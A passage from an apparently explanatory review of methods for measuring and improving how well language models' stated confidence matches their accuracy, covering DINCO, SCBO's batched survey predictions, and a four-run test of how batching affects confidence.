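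DINCO has the model generate rival answers and rate its confidence in each one in a *separate* prompt. If the confidences in the original answer and its rivals add up to more than 1, DINCO divides the original confidence by that total. With two incompatible birth years at 60% each, 0.6 becomes 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, and with five it becomes 0.2. A small language model reduces the weight of rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the original. DINCO then averages the result with the share of newly sampled answers that agree with the original.

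The separate prompts matter because a model that sees all the candidates at once can use arithmetic to make its numbers add up to 100%, which would hide the inconsistency the method has to detect. The table compares joint and separate rating on 914 difficult factual questions, using only confidence the models stated as numbers. The candidates in the separate prompts came from the joint prompts.

| Method | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
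|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates rated together | 33.8% | 0.632 | 53.5% | 0.566 |
| Rated separately, then divided by the total | 21.3% | 0.607 | 20.8% | 0.595 |
| DINCO | 16.1% | 0.605 | 7.9% | 0.697 |

Separate rating brought confidence much closer to accuracy, but for GPT-4.1 it distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly less well. The experiment introduced the separate prompts and the division together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

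DINCO also works on claims from long answers. It reduced the ECE of P(True) from 43.3% to 7.6% for claims in biographies written by Qwen3-8B. The main version used five rivals and five new answers, and took 32% more computation than sampling ten answers. On trivia questions, it was better calibrated than sampling 100 answers. Rivals in separate prompts can't influence each other, but poor ones can distort the total. Without the adjustment for overlapping rivals, the ECE of the divided scores rose from 17.1% to 35.8%.

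### Grouping related questions

When a model predicts a person's survey answers, questions in the same prompt should influence each other, because a person's view of religion, for example, helps predict their view of same-sex marriage. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models a description of each person and some of their real answers, then had the models predict how the person would answer other survey questions. The method batches similar questions and starts with those most like the ones the person has already answered, in the hope that good early predictions will help with later ones.

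Putting several questions in one prompt, with the grouping and order chosen rather than random, gave higher accuracy than asking one question per prompt in 46 of 48 comparisons. On the World Values Survey, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 54.3% when each question contributed one real answer as a reference. The method used 58% fewer prompt tokens on average and was 3.3 to 14 times faster. Grouping the questions at random reduced accuracy more than any other change the researchers tried, and random order also lowered accuracy.

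Part of the gain may come from the references rather than the neighbouring questions. In a batch of eight, every question can draw on eight real answers, while a question asked alone gets only one. A fair test would give the single question all eight. With three references, answers to a single question were still less accurate than answers to a batch with one reference per question on the World Values Survey (52.6%), but more accurate on the US General Social Survey (55.3% against 51.7%).

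Li and colleagues did not measure confidence. Confidence should rise if the other questions contain useful evidence. But the model also uses its own earlier predictions as evidence, so one wrong guess about a person's religion could lead to several wrong answers that seem to support each other.

### A test for any pipeline

Researchers have not tested most of these remedies on confidence. They have tried voting, balanced orders and the fitted model only on verdicts, and the survey method only on predicted answers. Feng measured answer probabilities. Tests of the comparison and rival methods measured confidence, but not whether it stays the same when unrelated items are added to the prompt. The two-step training for batches of three improved calibration, but the results don't show how much of the original error came from the other items in the batch.

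Anyone who relies on a model's confidence can check their own pipeline with four runs on the same items:

1. Each item alone.
2. The items in random batches (A).
3. Batches A again, with the labels renamed and the instruction slightly reworded.
4. The items in new random batches (B).

Every run should ask for an answer and a confidence in the same format. Xie and Alanwar recommend similar comparisons for verdicts. Asking for confidence as well requires no extra prompts. With 1,000 items in batches of 25, the four runs take 1,120 prompts.

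The results might look like this:

| Comparison | Answers changed | Average change in confidence, up or down | Confidence crossing a 90% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A reworded | 4% | 3 points | 5% |
| A and B | 12% | 8 points | 14% |

Here the new batches affect the model's confidence much more than the wording does. An overseer who checks every claim with confidence below 90% would check a noticeably different set after a reshuffle. Calculating these figures doesn't require knowing the right answers.

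If the correct answers are known, one can also measure the distortion by comparing results for the same items asked in batches and asked alone. This requires a fairly large sample. If 15% of the items switch between right and wrong, the margin of error for the change in accuracy is about 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 items and 5.4 with 200.

If the model's output is partly random, repeating the A batches unchanged shows how much of the variation is noise. Including an item twice in one batch, as Feng does, takes even less computation. If the model gives the same claim two different scores in one response, at least one is wrong, but equal scores may only mean that the model copied the first.
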